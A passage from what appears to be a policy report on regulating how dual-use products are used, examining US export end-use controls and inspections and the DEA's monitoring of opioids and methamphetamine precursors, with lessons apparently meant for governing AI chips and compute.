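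Restricting the seller's claims scales much better than restricting uses, because a company can sell a product with unlimited uses while proving and promoting only a few, and the regulator never has to list the rest. However, perhaps a fifth of use then falls outside anything the regulator has reviewed. In medicine, a trained professional stands between the company and the patient and can lose a licence for bad judgement. A product sold directly to the public has no such safeguard, so a limit on advertising would leave its uses almost unrestrained. It also would not deter a buyer who intends harm, since that buyer does not need the seller's encouragement.

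A duty to give notice of each new use looks better suited to a technology whose uses keep multiplying. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on AI systems that companies use internally, singles out new chemicals and pesticides, along with dangerous biological agents, as the closest industrial comparisons for advanced AI, because harm from them can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. But notice works only if somebody knows the existing uses and the company with the duty knows when a new one begins. A chemical processor usually knows, because it has to build or adapt a plant. The maker of a general-purpose product may learn about a new use only after a million customers have adopted it, and by then, as with asbestos, the regulator would need to ban an existing use. Notice could still work for a short list of named, dangerous uses that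 require preparation by a firm the regulator can find. The EPA's significant new use rules already take roughly that form, since they require notice only of the uses the agency has named.

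## End-use and end-user controls on exports

The Export Administration Regulations still apply to American goods, software and technology after they leave the country, so a Malaysian company that wants to resell an American machine to Iran needs US permission, just as the maker would. The regulations also cover some foreign products made with American technology. BIS's ability to enforce these rules abroad is much more limited than its legal authority. A state inspector who suspects that a farmer has misused a pesticide can drive to the field, but BIS officers have no police powers in the countries where restricted products end up and may need the host government's permission to visit.

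### A sale from start to finish

Suppose a firm in Ohio wants to sell a five-axis milling machine to a pump maker in Malaysia. Such machines can cut pump housings, but also parts for submarines and nuclear weapons. The firm first classifies the machine by finding its entry on BIS's control list, 2B001, which gives the reasons for control. A product with no entry is classed as EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. The firm then checks a chart that shows which reasons for control require a licence for each country. This machine needs a licence for Malaysia but generally not for Norway.

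Next the firm screens everyone involved in the sale, including the shipper, against several government lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the government reasonably believes are acting, or may start to act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Selling to a listed company usually requires a licence, even for ordinary goods, but the government does grant some. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences over four years for sales to listed companies, mostly the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The monthly rate fell by about 96 percent.

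The firm also asks what the machine will be used for, usually gets a signed statement from the buyer, and applies for a licence. BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, each of which recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days. A licence often comes with conditions, such as a ban on resale or on certain kinds of work. Officials at the other departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms.

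After delivery, an American official may visit the pump maker to check whether the machine is there and what it is making, though officials never visit most buyers.

### Catch-all controls

A control list cannot include everything that might help a weapons programme, because much of what such a programme buys is ordinary laboratory and factory equipment. Part 744 of the regulations covers such equipment through end-use controls, which depend on what an item will be used for. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces these controls to the early 1990s. Exporters need a licence for any item subject to the regulations if they know that it will help develop, produce or use nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The rules also cover some nuclear-energy uses and certain drones. A separate provision covers military end users, such as armed forces and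 companies that support them. It applies only to specified items for China, but to everything under the regulations for Russia.

In law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out also counts as knowing. BIS publishes examples of red flags, such as a buyer who turns down the installation and training that normally come with an expensive machine, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. A seller who notices a red flag must resolve it before shipping. If there are none, BIS's guidance lets the seller rely on what the customer says, so a buyer who lies convincingly to an incurious seller can complete a purchase without further checks by the seller or BIS. The knowledge test is a standard rather than a bright-line rule. It covers goods that nobody thought to list, but it is hard to enforce because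 prosecutors have to show the seller's state of mind.

Other rules in Part 744 restrict people instead of goods. A "US person", which includes American companies and anyone in the United States, may not support the same weapons programmes anywhere in the world, even if every item involved is foreign or freely available. CSET notes that "support" includes making a shipment easier. In October 2022 BIS used this power to stop US persons from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In November 2026 it added an end-use control, discussed in a later section, on AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

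BIS can also require a licence regardless of what the exporter knows. If it tells a company that a transaction could involve a forbidden use or user, the company "is informed" and needs a licence from then on, even for an item that is not on the control list. BIS can do this orally or by letter, without writing a general rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed to fall within the existing limits for China, now required a licence. Three months later Nvidia said the government had assured it that the licences would be granted.

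These letters are probably BIS's fastest instrument, and they suit cases where the agency has intelligence about one buyer that it can't publish. They are less suitable as general policy, because competitors may not know that a letter exists and outsiders can't tell whether BIS treats similar companies alike. The letters also don't cover foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or conduct wholly within the United States that involves no foreigners. CSET lists both among the limits of export controls.

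### Validated end users

Under BIS's validated end-user programme, which began in 2007, exporters can send specified items to specified facilities of approved companies in China and India without individual licences. To be approved, a company submits details of its ownership, its business and its plans for the goods to a committee of US agencies. Approved companies keep records and accept inspections. For a factory that will receive hundreds of shipments, one careful examination is likely to reveal more than hundreds of separate applications.

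The arrangement depends on inspectors having access, though, and in 2008 GAO found that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on how to inspect validated companies. It also depends on the programme lasting. By 2025 its main beneficiaries included chip factories in China owned by the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. That September BIS published a rule revoking their status, which it called a "loophole", though it did not accuse them of diverting anything. At the end of the year it gave both firms annual licences instead, and it now uses licences to control the factories' capacity and level of technology. A company deciding whether to admit American inspectors in exchange for easier shipments now has reason to wonder how long that benefit will last. This also matters for AI chips, because BIS opened a version of the programme to data centres in 2024.

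### What the inspections find

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. Specialists in the United States use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to select the checks, and export control officers based at embassies carry out most of them. A check is rated "favourable" if the buyer is complying fully, "unfavourable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, perhaps because the officer could not find the buyer or the buyer refused to cooperate.

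In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, but its annual report doesn't give the number of favourable results. Only 54 checks took place before shipment, when an unfavourable result can still stop the export. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a new law that may soon give Congress more detail by requiring yearly reports on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies.

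The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives five years of figures for exports to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,638 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,607 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,636 |
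| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,013 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,266 |

The ratios look worse than they are. BIS objected to a similar comparison in an audit of its Russia controls because most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, but BIS also rejected the auditors' recommendation that it estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, because it said a target would encourage rushed visits. Without such an estimate, neither BIS nor its critics can tell whether 174 checks is too few.

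In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government blocked an end-use check for 60 days, the buyer would go on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder, and after another 60 days could go on the Entity List. This gave Chinese companies a reason to want their government to allow the checks. Checks in China and Hong Kong nearly quadrupled in 2023, though the policy may explain only part of the increase, because China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in the winter of 2022–23.

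BIS's handling of the results is harder to defend. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in BIS's case system when the auditors looked, and in 23 of those cases nobody had made the visit. In 13 others the result was unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on the internal watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of future licence applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each record by hand.

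Some of this is due to a shortage of staff. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2022 and 2023, 12 in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), and 25 by July 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) asked for 65. He also asked to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its posts from 299 to 669. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the request for BIS as a whole at $450 million, up from $235 million. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

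More funding will not necessarily go where the gaps are. GAO found that BIS's funded posts grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but 104 of the 182 new posts went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, while the licensing side gained one. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. Commerce agreed that BIS needed one, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. In places without an export control officer, BIS may rely on Commerce staff whose main job is promoting American exports. In a review of firearms sales, GAO warned that the same person might introduce a foreign distributor to American sellers and later have to inspect it.

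Civil and criminal penalties together rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large cases account for much of the increase. A fine on Cadence, which makes chip-design software, made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment that reached a listed company. Large American exporters probably take penalties of this size seriously, but a Hong Kong trading company that can quickly shut down has little reason to.

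### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Trading companies of that kind are central to the best-documented failure of these controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned a wide range of technology exports to Russia. That summer the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems, many recovered from the battlefield, contained at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. Some components had reached Russia before the invasion, but Russia continued to buy foreign components afterwards. The Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were only 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

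Many of the components were ordinary chips that are also used in cars and washing machines. An American maker sells a batch to a distributor, and the distributor sells some to a trader in Hong Kong or Turkey, who ships them to Russia. The first sale often needs no licence, so the maker doesn't have to submit an end-use statement, and it may never learn the trader's name. The trader's owner can register another company before BIS lists the first one.

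Governments responded by concentrating on the most important goods. In July 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom identified 38 types of item that Russia was seeking for its weapons, and by February 2024 the list had grown to 50. With a shared list, banks and customs officers know which goods to look for. BIS also added more than 815 companies and people in Russia and elsewhere to the Entity List.

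The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS looked for diversion to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cited the "almost 20 percent" of non-favourable results as proof that the checks work, but that figure combines the 6 percent rated unfavourable with the 14 percent in which officers couldn't reach a conclusion. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that just under a third of the State Department's checks on arms exports in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. Neither agency's results are a good guide to exports in general, because both deliberately choose suspicious cases to check.

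The auditors also found that the specialists had no common method for choosing cases. One searched the past 12 months of shipments and another the past five years, and most did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines. They sifted millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. Follow-up was poor here too. One buyer supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's requests. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS had closed seven of the 290 investigations opened in those two years. A case generally takes four to five years, and a trading company may exist for much less time than that.

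The controls did make Russia pay more. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that the prices of controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere. For cheap components bought in bulk, a markup may be the most that export controls can achieve. The higher prices strain Russia's budget, but a missile uses so few chips that doubling their price won't prevent its use.

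### Affiliates of listed companies

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary instead of an outside trader. BIS long treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as unlisted unless the Entity List named it, although the connection was a red flag. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule added stakes together, so a factory was covered if one listed firm owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. A seller who knew that a listed firm held a stake, but not how large it was, had to find out or apply for a licence.

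The rule has a sound rationale, because registering a subsidiary is much quicker than adding one to the Entity List. But it makes screening harder, because checking a name against a list takes seconds, while tracing a Chinese company's shareholders can take days and may not produce an answer. Owners can also avoid the rule by reducing their stake to 49 percent. Even so, the old policy was so easy to get around that the extra work seems justified, at least for sensitive goods.

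There has been little chance to find out, because the rule had been in force for only about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year, on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce, and *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reported that China had also extended the suspension of its own measures by two months, including export controls on 16 American organisations. For now, a seller can again treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company, while preparing for a rule that may apply again in January 2027. Using a security control as a bargaining chip may be worthwhile if the other side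 concedes enough in return, but it weakens the claim that the control was necessary.

### Whether anyone can verify a promise about use

Some critics think that end-use promises are nearly worthless in China. In a 2023 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that BIS approved most requests to transfer controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though those companies were likely to break their commitments not to share it with the defence sector (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). End use is also hard to verify in any country. An inspector can confirm that a milling machine is in the right building and see it making pump housings, but it may have made missile parts the month before.

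Defenders of the system reply that visits catch some violations and that buyers have reasons to comply. A factory that wants spare parts, software updates and a second machine has a lot to lose from an unfavourable rating. *Digitizing Export Controls*, a 2021 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concluded that the US government could monitor exported equipment fairly well outside China. An engineer who sees a wing spar, for example, can often tell whether it is for a civilian or a military aircraft.

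CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*, which Microsoft funded, also examined monitoring products between visits. The manufacturer would build a secure chip into the product, and the operator would have to log in by face, voice or thumbprint. The product would report who was using it and what it was doing, and someone could switch it off remotely if the use broke the licence. The idea has precedents. Some early licences for machine tools required the buyer to print a record for BIS of what the machine was making. Companies already use location tracking to detect, for example, that a mainframe computer is in Iran.

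Continuous records would address the problem of the milling machine much better than occasional visits, and might let BIS approve sales that it now refuses. They would also produce a great deal of data for someone to analyse. Officials told CSIS that the licensing agencies had neither the staff nor the skills for this, and most interviewees wanted the manufacturer to analyse the data and report anything odd. However, the manufacturer would have an interest in keeping its customer. Switching off some products, such as aircraft, could also be dangerous, although switching off a flight simulator would hurt nobody.

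Buyers may also refuse the device or defeat it. European customers already tend to insist that sellers disable such tracking because they fear American intelligence agencies, and CSIS expected that someone would eventually break any version of the technology. If a foreign competitor offers an equivalent machine without the monitoring, the rule may just move the sale abroad, as happened when strict American controls helped foreign makers of night-vision goggles grow. CSIS also concluded that the system would not work for parts and components or fit inside finished chips, which rules out most of what investigators found in Russian weapons. It is more promising for large, expensive machines with few suppliers. People interviewed for the study said that SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, had already decided that extra production capacity was worth intrusive monitoring.

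## The closed distribution system for controlled drugs and their precursors

In most cases, BIS never checks where goods went after it approved their export. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has far more information about the products it regulates, which include opioid painkillers, stimulants and sedatives. American law lets it track these drugs from the factory to the pharmacy, and every company in the chain needs its permission to trade them. This is probably the most complete monitoring system the US government runs for any dual-use product. Yet deaths from opioid pills kept rising between 2006 and 2014, while the system recorded the sale of more than 100 billion of them.

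### From the factory to the pharmacy

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by their medical use, potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II has the tightest rules for drugs that doctors may prescribe, and includes the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Schedule V has the loosest rules, and includes some cough syrups containing codeine.

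Importers, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, hospitals and doctors must register with DEA, which has about 1.7 million registrants. Officials call the system "closed" because controlled drugs may pass only from one registrant to another until a patient receives them. Any transaction outside the system is diversion. A company that loses its registration can't legally handle the drugs.

DEA also caps the supply of Schedule I and II drugs, a control with no equivalent in pesticide or export law. Each year it takes an estimate of medical need from the FDA and sets an aggregate production quota for each drug, which is the most that all manufacturers together may make. It then divides that total among the companies that make the drug in bulk and sets separate quotas for the companies that turn it into tablets.

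When a pharmacy runs low on oxycodone, an authorised person signs a DEA order form (Form 222 or its electronic equivalent) and sends it to a distributor. DEA made minor changes to its rules on who may sign in March 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements*. The distributor ships the tablets, often on the same day, and later reports the sale to a DEA database called the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), about 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year to ARCOS, and they must report at least quarterly. ARCOS records quantities, while a separate law, covered in a later section, provides for tracing individual packages of medicine.

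Before shipping, the distributor must decide whether the order is suspicious. Under the regulations, suspicious orders "include" those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The distributor must report a suspicious order to DEA, then either refuse to ship it or investigate until it has good reason to think the drugs won't be diverted. This is the only check before the drugs move, and it is done by a private company that could lose the sale.

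ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy. The states keep their own databases of prescriptions, and DEA has to ask for access. Some states require a subpoena and others a search warrant, and in 2019 Vermont did not let the police see its data.

### A hundred billion pills

ARCOS data became public because the Washington Post and HD Media, a West Virginia publisher, fought a year-long legal battle for it, according to KFF Health News' *America was saturated with 76 billion pain pills for half a decade*. The first release, in July 2019, covered 2006 to 2012 and showed 76 billion pills of oxycodone and hydrocodone, another opioid painkiller. A second release extended the data to the end of 2014 and brought the total to more than 100 billion. Annual shipments rose from 8.4 billion pills in 2006 to 12.8 billion in 2011, according to The Press Democrat's *More than 100 billion pain pills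 saturated US over nine years*. The 2011 peak was about 41 pills for every person in the country.

*Overdoses soared even as prescription pain pills plunged* (Rich and Ovalle, 2023) reports that Mingo County, West Virginia, received enough pills between 2006 and 2009 to give each resident 274 a year. Over a decade, two pharmacies a few blocks apart in a town of fewer than 3,200 people received 20 million pills, or more than 600 per resident a year.

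A high count does not prove diversion, because a pharmacy may serve a hospital or a large rural area. Doctors had also prescribed most of these pills, partly because drug companies had persuaded them that the risk of addiction was low. But no plausible medical need explains 20 million pills in a town of that size. A small team at DEA could have covered most of the market by watching nine companies, since six distributors handled 76 percent of the pills shipped from 2006 to 2014 and three manufacturers made 85 percent.

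### Missing and unread data

A monitoring programme can fail because nobody collects the right data, nobody analyses it, or nobody acts on the results. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since a new reporting rule may fix the first failure but not the last. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found all three failures at DEA.

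Companies did not have to report sales of nine opioid compounds to ARCOS. These compounds were sold under more than 20 brand names, and Florida's medical examiners had detected one of them, tramadol, in 949 people who died of overdoses. ARCOS also left out benzodiazepines, the sedatives involved in more than 30 percent of opioid overdoses. These gaps explain little of the failure, because ARCOS did cover oxycodone and hydrocodone, which accounted for most of the pills.

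The reports of suspicious orders were in a much worse state. DEA set up a central database for them in 2008. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors were required to report, but the database held reports from only eight of them, all of which had signed agreements with DEA after earlier violations. The others sent their reports to DEA's field offices, as the regulations required. When the reviewers asked to see those reports, staff at several offices could not find them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke" because field staff had no access to it until 2017. GAO later heard that some field offices kept the reports on paper in accordion folders.

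DEA also knew little about many of the people it registered. It rarely investigated doctors or pharmacies before registering them, and relied on a valid state licence and applicants' own answers about past misconduct. Someone who lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day. One doctor whose registration DEA had revoked for serious misconduct moved to another state and got a new one, over the objections of the office that had brought the revocation case.

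The data DEA did receive reached analysts slowly. Because some companies reported only once a quarter, the official in charge could not compile the lists of suspect buyers for 2017 until 2018. Analysts then did fairly little with the data. In 2018 field offices sent the ARCOS unit about 800 requests, about 60 percent of which were to check whether a company's reported sales and purchases matched its trading partners' reports. GAO found only one automated analysis, a quarterly comparison of drug purchases with local population. It suggested several others, such as looking for companies that delete unusually many transactions, or for places where deliveries rise while prescriptions do not. None of these requires advanced methods, and some distributors were already using algorithms to screen their own orders.

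Faster reporting would probably not have helped much. Most of the industry representatives GAO asked saw little value in reporting suspicious orders to DEA in real time, and one, from a pharmacists' association, said that "trends don't happen in a day". The representatives had an interest in avoiding new duties, but the West Virginia shipments support their view, because those shipments went on for years and a system running twelve months late could still have caught them.

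A more serious problem was that no distributor could see its competitors' sales. A pharmacy that splits a huge order among five distributors can look ordinary to each of them. Cloud providers checking their customers have the same problem. Only DEA had the combined figures, and until it introduced a lookup tool in February 2018, distributors had no way to find out from it how much other companies were selling to a customer. Even the improved version of the tool, released a year later, handled one pharmacy at a time and allowed one employee per company to log in, although some distributors supply thousands of pharmacies.

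### Warnings that nobody acted on

DEA could tell that the supply of oxycodone was growing from the annual quota it set itself. It raised the quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, about four and a half times as much, and made the first large cut in 2017, to 101,500 kilograms. The quota was supposed to match medical need, but DEA judged need largely by what doctors were prescribing. Overprescribing therefore tended to justify a higher quota, and the quota rose with demand instead of restraining it.

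DEA also became less willing to use its strongest enforcement power, the immediate suspension order, which bars a registrant from handling controlled drugs as soon as it is issued. An order to show cause only starts a hearing, and the registrant can usually keep trading until the hearing ends. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted both types of order.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
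|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Part of the drop in suspensions after 2012 came from the end of two large operations against "pill mills" in Florida, clinics that sold opioids with no real medical purpose. Those operations had led to the suspension of 63 registrations. But DEA issued only one suspension in Florida over the next five years. Officials also mentioned a 2012 case against Cardinal Health, one of the largest distributors. A judge temporarily blocked the suspension because DEA had held back much of its evidence, and ruled for the agency once he had seen it. DEA's lawyers responded by asking investigators for more proof. Relations between the two groups were already bad (a former head of the agency called them "toxic"),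 and some investigators stopped sending cases. The slower procedure was no substitute for suspensions, because from 2010 to 2017 the head of DEA took nearly ten months on average to make a final decision after a judge's recommendation.

Many people blamed Congress instead. DEA could suspend a registrant who posed an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", and the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016 defined that phrase narrowly. DEA now has to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. *DEA Administrative Decisions* (Hull 2018) recalls heavy press criticism that the law had crippled the agency. That account does not fit the table very well, because suspensions had already fallen from 45 to 5 before the law passed, though the law may have kept them low. DEA's then acting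 head told the reviewers that evidence of harm from a year earlier would no longer be enough. This is likely to matter most in cases against distributors, whose shipments cause harm slowly and through many other people.

### The Masters case

The distributors had the same trouble acting on what they knew. *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, describes in unusual detail how one company handled its warnings. In 2008 DEA accused Masters, a distributor, of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters paid $500,000 and built a new screening system. For each drug, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total over the previous six months. The program held any order that took the pharmacy past that limit within 30 days, along with orders that were unusually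 frequent or oddly timed. Employees were then supposed to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and compare the order with a list of everything the pharmacy had recently dispensed.

The program worked as designed, but the employees often ignored it. They deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered a hold, then shipped them without telling DEA. One pharmacy explained its large oxycodone orders by saying that it supplied two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters asked for the homes' names. Employees approved some orders as within the pharmacy's limit, although the computer had held them for exceeding it. They shipped others "with reservation". Several pharmacies also showed warning signs unrelated to order size. At one, customers paid cash for 85 percent of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Another was buying oxycodone at $39 when insurers reimbursed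 $32.

Those other signs matter because the program had a weakness even as designed. It compared each pharmacy's orders with that pharmacy's own past orders, so it would not flag a pharmacy that had always ordered far too much.

DEA revoked Masters' registration in 2015, nearly seven years after its first accusation, and the court upheld the decision. The court agreed with DEA that an order of unusual size, frequency or pattern is suspicious from the start, and that a distributor must report it unless a real investigation removes the suspicion. It rejected Masters' argument that an order became suspicious only when an employee concluded that it was. This moved the duty closer to a bright-line rule, because a computer can apply the test. But the court also held that the listed features were only examples, which kept the duty partly a standard, and Hull notes that the industry kept complaining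 that the regulations were unclear.

Firmer action seems to have saved lives in Florida. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues, writing in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2016, compared overdose deaths in Florida and North Carolina before and after Florida's crackdown on pill mills, which combined new state laws with DEA operations. They estimated that the crackdown prevented about 1,000 deaths in 34 months. The two states differ in other ways, and the study can't separate DEA's contribution from the state's. Still, it suggests that DEA's main failure was in not acting on its data, which were enough to identify the worst pharmacies.

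### Reforms and settlements

Congress responded in 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, a broad opioid law that required DEA to build a central database of suspicious orders and to share ARCOS data with distributors. DEA opened the database in October 2019. Companies that use it must give a reason for each report, but at first they could still report by email, fax or telephone instead. DEA proposed more detailed rules for these reports in *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020) and opened another 60-day comment period on the subject in July 2026.

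DEA's analysis has improved. In 2021 it introduced a new data system, a platform that shows geographical trends and outliers in drug sales, and a portal that sends leads to field offices. GAO objected at one stage that DEA was measuring outputs, such as the number of leads, without showing how these would reduce diversion, but it has since closed all four of its recommendations as implemented.

Lawsuits by states, cities and counties led to the largest payments, far above the $35 million that the manufacturer Mallinckrodt paid the Justice Department in 2017. In 2022 the three biggest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, settled for up to $21 billion over 18 years. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed that year to pay a combined total of nearly $14 billion. The Supreme Court rejected the first plan from Purdue Pharma, which makes the oxycodone brand OxyContin, in 2024.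 A bankruptcy judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion in November 2025.

The conditions of the distributors' settlement may matter more than the money. The three companies must stop shipping suspicious orders, keep sales staff out of decisions about them, and set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data, so that each can see what a pharmacy buys from the others. This would close a gap that DEA left open for decades, at least for companies that take part. Rich and Ovalle found that the same three distributors handled 83 percent of these pills by 2019, so those companies make up most of the market.

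All of this came late. Pill shipments peaked in 2011 and had fallen by 45 percent by 2019. Rich and Ovalle attribute the fall to several causes, including enforcement, state laws, new prescribing guidelines and doctors' growing distrust of the manufacturers. Many people who were dependent on pills turned to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, which killed about 75,000 Americans in 2022. The 300 or so counties that received the most pills per person up to 2013 later had the highest death rates from heroin and fentanyl. This is only a correlation, and poverty or weak health services could explain both. But it fits the view of Daniel Ciccarone, a researcher they interviewed, that the pills made many people dependent and the later cuts pushed them towards heroin. If he is right, monitoring is most useful before many people depend on the product, which is when DEA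 was raising the quotas.

### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

DEA also monitors precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Most have ordinary uses. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, for example, are decongestants that can be turned into methamphetamine. The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, from the late 1980s, required companies to keep records of listed chemicals and sell them only to buyers who identified themselves and certified a lawful use. It originally exempted finished medicines, and traffickers soon started buying tablets in bulk.

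In May 1995 DEA shut down two companies that had been supplying more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine made in the United States. In a 2009 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Dobkin and Nicosia treated the closures as a natural experiment. Nothing else about the market had changed so suddenly, so a sharp break in the monthly data was probably caused by the closures. They used DEA's records of drug prices and purity, along with hospital, treatment and arrest data, mostly from California.

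| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price per gram | Rose from $30 to $100 | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 percent to 20 percent | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions related to amphetamines | Fell by 50 percent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 percent | Near their old level within 18 months |

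Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial drop in property or violent crime, which counts against the idea that crime falls quickly when a drug's supply is cut.

Removing half of an industry's raw material disrupted it for at most 18 months, because other suppliers took over. But if hospital admissions returned to their earlier level at a steady rate over that period, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions and required action against only two companies. Few drug policies achieve so much with so little effort. The authorities could have prolonged the disruption by going after the replacement suppliers as they appeared.

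How well a control works also seems to depend on where in the supply chain it applies. Cunningham and Liu (*Addiction*, 2003) studied methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states after several federal precursor rules. Admissions fell after rules aimed at the bulk products that large producers used, but a rule aimed at products used mostly by small producers had little effect.

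Later rules nevertheless concentrated on small buyers. From 2004 many states moved cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter, and a federal law did the same nationwide in 2006. Customers have to show identification and sign a logbook, and may buy no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day. In a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared states that had adopted their rules with states that had not yet done so. They found that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36 percent, but they found no sign that people used less methamphetamine.

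Both findings make sense if large producers, increasingly in Mexico, supplied most users and did not buy their ingredients at American pharmacies. Having fewer home laboratories is still a benefit, because they cause fires, burns and poisonings, often with children in the house. But the decline was partly temporary. Groups of buyers learned to stay under the limit at each of many pharmacies, and the number of laboratories that police reported more than doubled between 2007 and 2010. When Mexico restricted the same precursors, large producers there switched to other chemicals. American deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from about 1,900 in 2010 to 34,000 in 2022, although many of those who died had also taken fentanyl.

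The best recent evidence that precursor controls work may come from fentanyl. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024. In *Science* in January 2026, a group including the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins argued that a supply interruption was partly responsible, perhaps because China had tightened its control of precursors. Fentanyl's purity fell around the same time, and deaths also fell in Canada, which American policies would not explain. The link to China is still conjecture, and the history of methamphetamine gives little reason to expect an interruption to last.

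### Patients who need the drugs

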